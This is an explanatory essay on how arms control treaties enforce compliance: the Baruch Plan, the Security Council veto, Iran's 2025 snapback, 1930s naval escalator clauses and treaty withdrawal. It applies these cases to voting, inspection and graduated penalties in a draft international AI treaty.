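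The authority's plants would have stood in many countries, so a host government could seize one. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but a country that seized a working plant could do it in 12 months, or less if it had prepared secretly. He thought this left too little time to discuss the response at length. He therefore wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as seizing a plant or obstructing the authority, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them.

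The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an earlier American plan, left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. Baruch later added enforcement to the American proposal.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, agreed that violators should be punished. In a February 1947 speech, printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he also accepted that the control body could take some decisions by majority. But he said that sanctions had to follow Article 27 of the UN Charter, which requires the permanent members to agree. He argued that dropping that rule would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were likely to cheat. He also objected that the United States would go on making bombs until the others had accepted its whole plan.

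Gromyko called it groundless to claim that unanimity could protect a violator, but that is hard to accept when the violator is a permanent member and can vote against any penalty. He had more reason to distrust a rule without a veto. The United States could usually count on a majority in the Security Council in 1947, so the majority could have authorised penalties against the Soviet Union but would hardly ever have authorised them against the United States.

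Time magazine made the more practical objection that a nation willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse its punishment, whatever it had signed. A majority vote for "immediate" punishment of a great power could have meant war.

Kihss (1946) reported for the New York Herald Tribune that the Commission adopted the Baruch Plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so abolishing the veto needed Soviet consent. But the veto was probably not the only obstacle. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and that Gromyko said decades later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

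Governments have rarely given a treaty body the power to punish. Lippert examines 19 agreements on conventional arms in Europe since 1918 and finds only three whose executive bodies had authority to enforce them. Each of the three followed a surrender to an international coalition. Even with that authority, the commissions set up after the First World War had to appeal to the victorious governments when a defeated state did not comply.

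Permanent members of the Security Council can still veto sanctions or the use of force. A decision on either needs nine of the 15 votes and no vote against it from a permanent member. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. In March 2014 Russia cast the only vote against a resolution declaring the referendum in Crimea invalid, and the resolution failed despite 13 votes in favor. A permanent member can also use its veto to protect a state that isn't on the Council. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed further sanctions on North Korea that the other 13 members supported.

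One argument for the veto is that it prevents the Council from ordering measures against a nuclear power that its members could carry out only by fighting that power. If members lack the means or the will to do that, then without the veto the Council would make a decision that nobody carries out.

### How snapback reversed the veto

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran kept the veto but changed the question the Council voted on. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, ended the earlier UN sanctions but included a *snapback* clause, under which the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The procedure had four steps.

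1. A state that took part in the deal notified the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another.
2. A 30-day clock started. If no member had proposed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
3. The Council voted on whether to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto the continuation.
4. If no such resolution passed, the old sanctions returned at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

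In an ordinary vote, either Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. Under snapback, they needed nine votes to stop the old sanctions from returning, and the United States, Britain or France could still veto the attempt. Snapback was easier to accept in 2015 because the clause would lapse after ten years and because returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed while the deal allowed them.

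The first attempt to use snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran failed in a dispute over who could start the process. In August 2020 the United States gave notice to the Security Council. It had left the nuclear deal two years earlier but argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the 15 Council members objected, and the Council's president took no further action. The United States declared in September that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government agreed.

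France, Germany and Britain, which were still in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same vote on 26 September, and the sanctions returned at the end of the following day.

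The opponents of sanctions were five votes short, so no permanent member needed to use its veto. But the rule still decided the outcome, because under the ordinary procedure the same nine members would have had just enough votes to impose sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution.

Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the three European countries had lost the right to start the process because they had not kept their own commitments or properly followed the deal's procedure for settling disputes. On 18 October, when the clause would have lapsed, Russia, China and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired.

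Governments then applied different rules. The European Union and Britain restored their own sanctions, and Turkey froze the assets of listed Iranian companies and individuals. Russia and China did not apply the UN measures, and they opposed reviving the committee and expert panel that had monitored them. China also remained the main buyer of Iran's oil, but buying oil did not in itself breach the restored resolutions, which cover arms, missiles, nuclear trade and frozen assets. Snapback removed the power to block the decision, but Russia and China could still decline to carry it out. It also added only limited economic pressure, because the United States had already restored its own much broader sanctions in 2018.

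The clause was also slow in practice, despite its 30-day clock. Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019, and the Europeans waited more than six years to give notice. They had hoped to revive the deal, and they could carry out the threat of snapback only once, since it restored all the UN sanctions together. They finally had to choose because the clause was about to lapse.

### Escalator clauses in the naval treaties

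The naval treaties of the 1930s let a party respond without a vote or the others' permission. They limited the number and size of warships, but an *escalator clause* released a party from a limit when another state's shipbuilding threatened its security. The party judged the threat for itself, told the others what it would build and consulted them.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy had not accepted these limits, so the treaty included a clause to cover new construction by outsiders like them. If one party claimed an increase under the clause, the others could make a proportionate one. In 1936 Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap, and the United States then claimed the same right.

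The later London treaty of March 1936, which Japan did not join, limited battleships to 35,000 tons. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to confirm that it was not building anything larger, and Japan refused to say. They treated the refusal as enough to invoke the treaty's escalator clause, and on 30 June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. By then Japan had been building the battleship *Yamato* for 238 days. It displaced about 64,000 tons, far more than any ship the new limit allowed.

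The clause let the parties respond to Japan's silence without proving what Japan was doing, and it relaxed a single limit while leaving the rest of the treaty in force. Japan could not block its use. But the clause did nothing to stop the *Yamato*, and it allowed everyone to build bigger ships. If the danger comes from the technology itself, an escalator clause adds to that danger as withdrawal does, though in smaller steps.

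If each party interprets a clause for itself, the party that others fear can use it too. The Anglo-German agreement of 1935 let Germany raise its submarine fleet from 45% of British tonnage to 100% if Germany judged that the situation required it, and Germany claimed this right in December 1938. Lippert notes that none of these naval agreements created a body to oversee them, so no neutral official could question such a claim.

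### Who decides in the draft AI treaty?

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines several of these rules. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. All the council's active decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body.

| Decision | Who takes it | Could the United States or China block it if accused? |
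|---|---|---|
| Allow a run between the two compute thresholds | American and Chinese inspectors, both on site | No, either side can refuse permission |
| Pause an approved run | Technical body | Yes, by veto |
| Tighten a threshold in an emergency | Head of the technical body, for 30 days | Yes, when the 30 days end |
| Inspect a suspected site | Executive Council | Yes |
| Find a violation and demand chips | Executive Council | Yes |
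| Use cyberattacks or military force | Any party | No |
| Rule afterwards that such an attack was unjustified | Executive Council | An attacker with a seat could block the ruling |

In the first row, a large declared run cannot begin unless both countries agree, so a disagreement stops it. In the fourth, an inspection also needs both to agree, so a disagreement keeps inspectors out of a hidden site. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention a requested inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority of its members. The accuser and the accused cannot vote.

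Even when inspections go ahead unless members vote to stop them, governments may not request any. No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The draft also makes it easier to use force alone than to inspect jointly. If China blocked an inspection of a Chinese site, the United States could still attack the site, provided it had credible evidence and considered the attack necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines for explanations and inspections will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but a party that expects a veto has little reason to wait. The draft reduces this problem slightly by giving both countries everything the technical body learns, so neither can use a veto to keep existing evidence from the other.

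Excluding the accused from the vote would not work well on a council of two, because the accuser would then decide alone. A larger council would solve that but add members who might protect the accused. If each neutral member independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to a response, as assumed earlier, two members would both agree 64% of the time and five would all agree 33% of the time. Scher and colleagues prefer a small group so that it can act quickly.

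States outside the rivalry might help to judge disputes. Lippert finds that such states took part in eight of the nine agreements he counts as successful, but in only one that failed, the Minsk accords on Ukraine. This is weak evidence that their involvement caused the successes, because he studied only 19 varied cases and some of the successes, such as the demilitarisation of the Åland Islands in the Baltic, were easier. He also finds only a weak link between success and the overall authority of treaty bodies.

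### What can a state do lawfully before it acts?

A state that wants out of an agreement can often withdraw instead of breaking it. Most arms treaties allow a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The other parties may dispute its reasons but cannot vote to keep it in. It remains bound until the notice period ends.

| Agreement | Notice required |
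|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year |
| INF Treaty | 6 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues | 12 months |
| AI agreement proposed by Finke | 4 months |

A state can use the notice period before it leaves a treaty to prepare for what the treaty forbids. In December 1934, Japan gave two years' notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and this ended the treaty for every party. Japan's naval architects worked on the *Yamato* during those two years, because the treaty let them design a ship that it forbade Japan to build. A shipyard laid down the hull in November 1937, less than a year after the limits expired. Under an AI agreement, a departing state could similarly write training code, prepare data and order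 power equipment, unless the treaty restricted these too. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to give up its chip clusters, which is meant to prevent it from using the notice period to get a head start.

A party could still leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, Finke explains, it can do so if all the others consent, if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. It can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw, but only if the old circumstances were essential to its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke finds such changes hard to anticipate, but thinks one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members. A government determined to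 leave could exaggerate that threat, much as Russia in 1870 cited changes to the settlement of 1856.

The Vienna Convention also allows the other parties to suspend or end a treaty by unanimous agreement after a serious breach, and the violator has no vote. One party can suspend its own obligations without the others' agreement if the breach radically changes every party's position. That exception suits arms control, where one state's cheating may endanger all the rest. It allows an injured party to stop complying, but it does not make the violator resume compliance. A state that leaves a treaty is still responsible for what it did while bound by it.

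Members may still disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could therefore be argued that the treaty still bound North Korea, but the country went on to build nuclear weapons.

### Why not make the response automatic?

A treaty could also remove the vote by making a penalty automatic when a party fails a test. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a similar approach to compliance, in which states would design their AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would break a specified treaty. No council would have to decide at that moment. This could prevent violations that depend on such agents, but the other parties would still need to know that the state was not also running agents without the restriction.

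An automatic penalty has a different weakness, which is that most alarms may be false. Suppose that 2% of parties cheat in a given year. A test catches 90% of those that cheat, but it also wrongly flags 5% of those that comply. Out of 1,000 checks on parties, 20 involve a cheat and 980 do not. The test flags

0.9 × 20 = 18 cheats and 0.05 × 980 = 49 compliant parties.

Only 18 of the 67 flagged parties, about 27%, have cheated. Although the test sounds accurate, an automatic penalty would punish nearly three innocent parties for every guilty one, because compliant parties far outnumber cheaters. If 20% of parties cheated instead of 2%, about 82% of the flags would be correct.

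The draft AI treaty would quickly run into this problem because it allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on one party's territory. If a similar test covered 400 data centres in a country once a year and 2% of them were cheating, the compliant ones would produce about 20 false alarms. Investigating those would use up all the inspections for the year.

Repeating the test helps a great deal, provided that the second result does not depend on the same mistake as the first.

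| Tests failed in a row | Chance that the party has cheated | Share of all cheats that fail every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 90% |
| 2 | 87% | 81% |
| 3 | 99% | 73% |

Waiting for three failures almost eliminates false accusations, but it lets more than a quarter of the cheats go. How many failures the parties should require depends on what they intend to do. Let P be the chance that a flagged party has cheated, B the benefit of a measure if it has, and H the harm if it has not. The measure does more good than harm on average when

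P × B > (1 − P) × H, or P > H/(B + H).

If pausing one training run brings a benefit of 10 when the party has cheated and does harm of 1 when it is innocent, a pause is justified once P, the probability that it has cheated, exceeds 9%. One failed test is enough for that. If suspending all the party's large data centres would bring a benefit of 30 against a cheat and do harm of 30 to an innocent party, P must exceed 50%, which takes two failed tests. Destroying the data centres might bring a benefit of 50 but do harm of 500 to an innocent party, through the damage and any retaliation, so P must exceed 91%, which takes three failed tests. These values are guesses, but the order of the measures should hold for any reasonable values. The parties can order a pause on much weaker evidence because they can undo it if it proves to be a mistake.

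The same reasoning suggests different voting rules for different measures. If one government's accusation is enough to start a pause of a few days, the 41% of false accusations that get through will cause limited harm, but the same rule would be reckless for military action. A rival could also abuse the pause by making repeated accusations, so the treaty might limit how often a party can trigger one or make the accuser pay for losses when the accusation proves false.

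The parties would also have to decide what happens when a pause is due to end. If the pause lapses unless the council extends it, the violator's protector can block the extension. If it continues until the council lifts it, as with snapback, the accuser can block its removal. A majority vote among members other than the accuser and the accused avoids both problems, but only if there are enough such members and the violator has not won them over.

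The main objection to graduated steps is that they take time. If each of three tests takes a week, the parties need 21 days before they can use the most severe measure. A thousand H100 chips running at half speed would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, so if the tests began on the first day of the run, the parties would have two days left to act. Ten thousand chips would reach the limit in 2.3 days, during the first test.

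A pause answers part of this objection because it stops the run while the tests continue. It can also serve as a test. Suppose that 80% of cheats would refuse an order to pause, but only 10% of compliant parties would. Of the 67 flagged parties, about 14 cheats and five compliant parties would refuse. A party that refuses would then have about a 75% chance of being a cheat, up from 27%, and the parties would learn this within hours. But a violator might pause at one site and continue at another, or stop just before each penalty and resume later.

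Starting with mild measures and escalating gradually makes sense only while the facts are in doubt. If a government announces a prohibited run or expels the inspectors, the other parties don't need to rule out a false alarm, and starting with the mildest measure would give the violator more time without gaining them anything.
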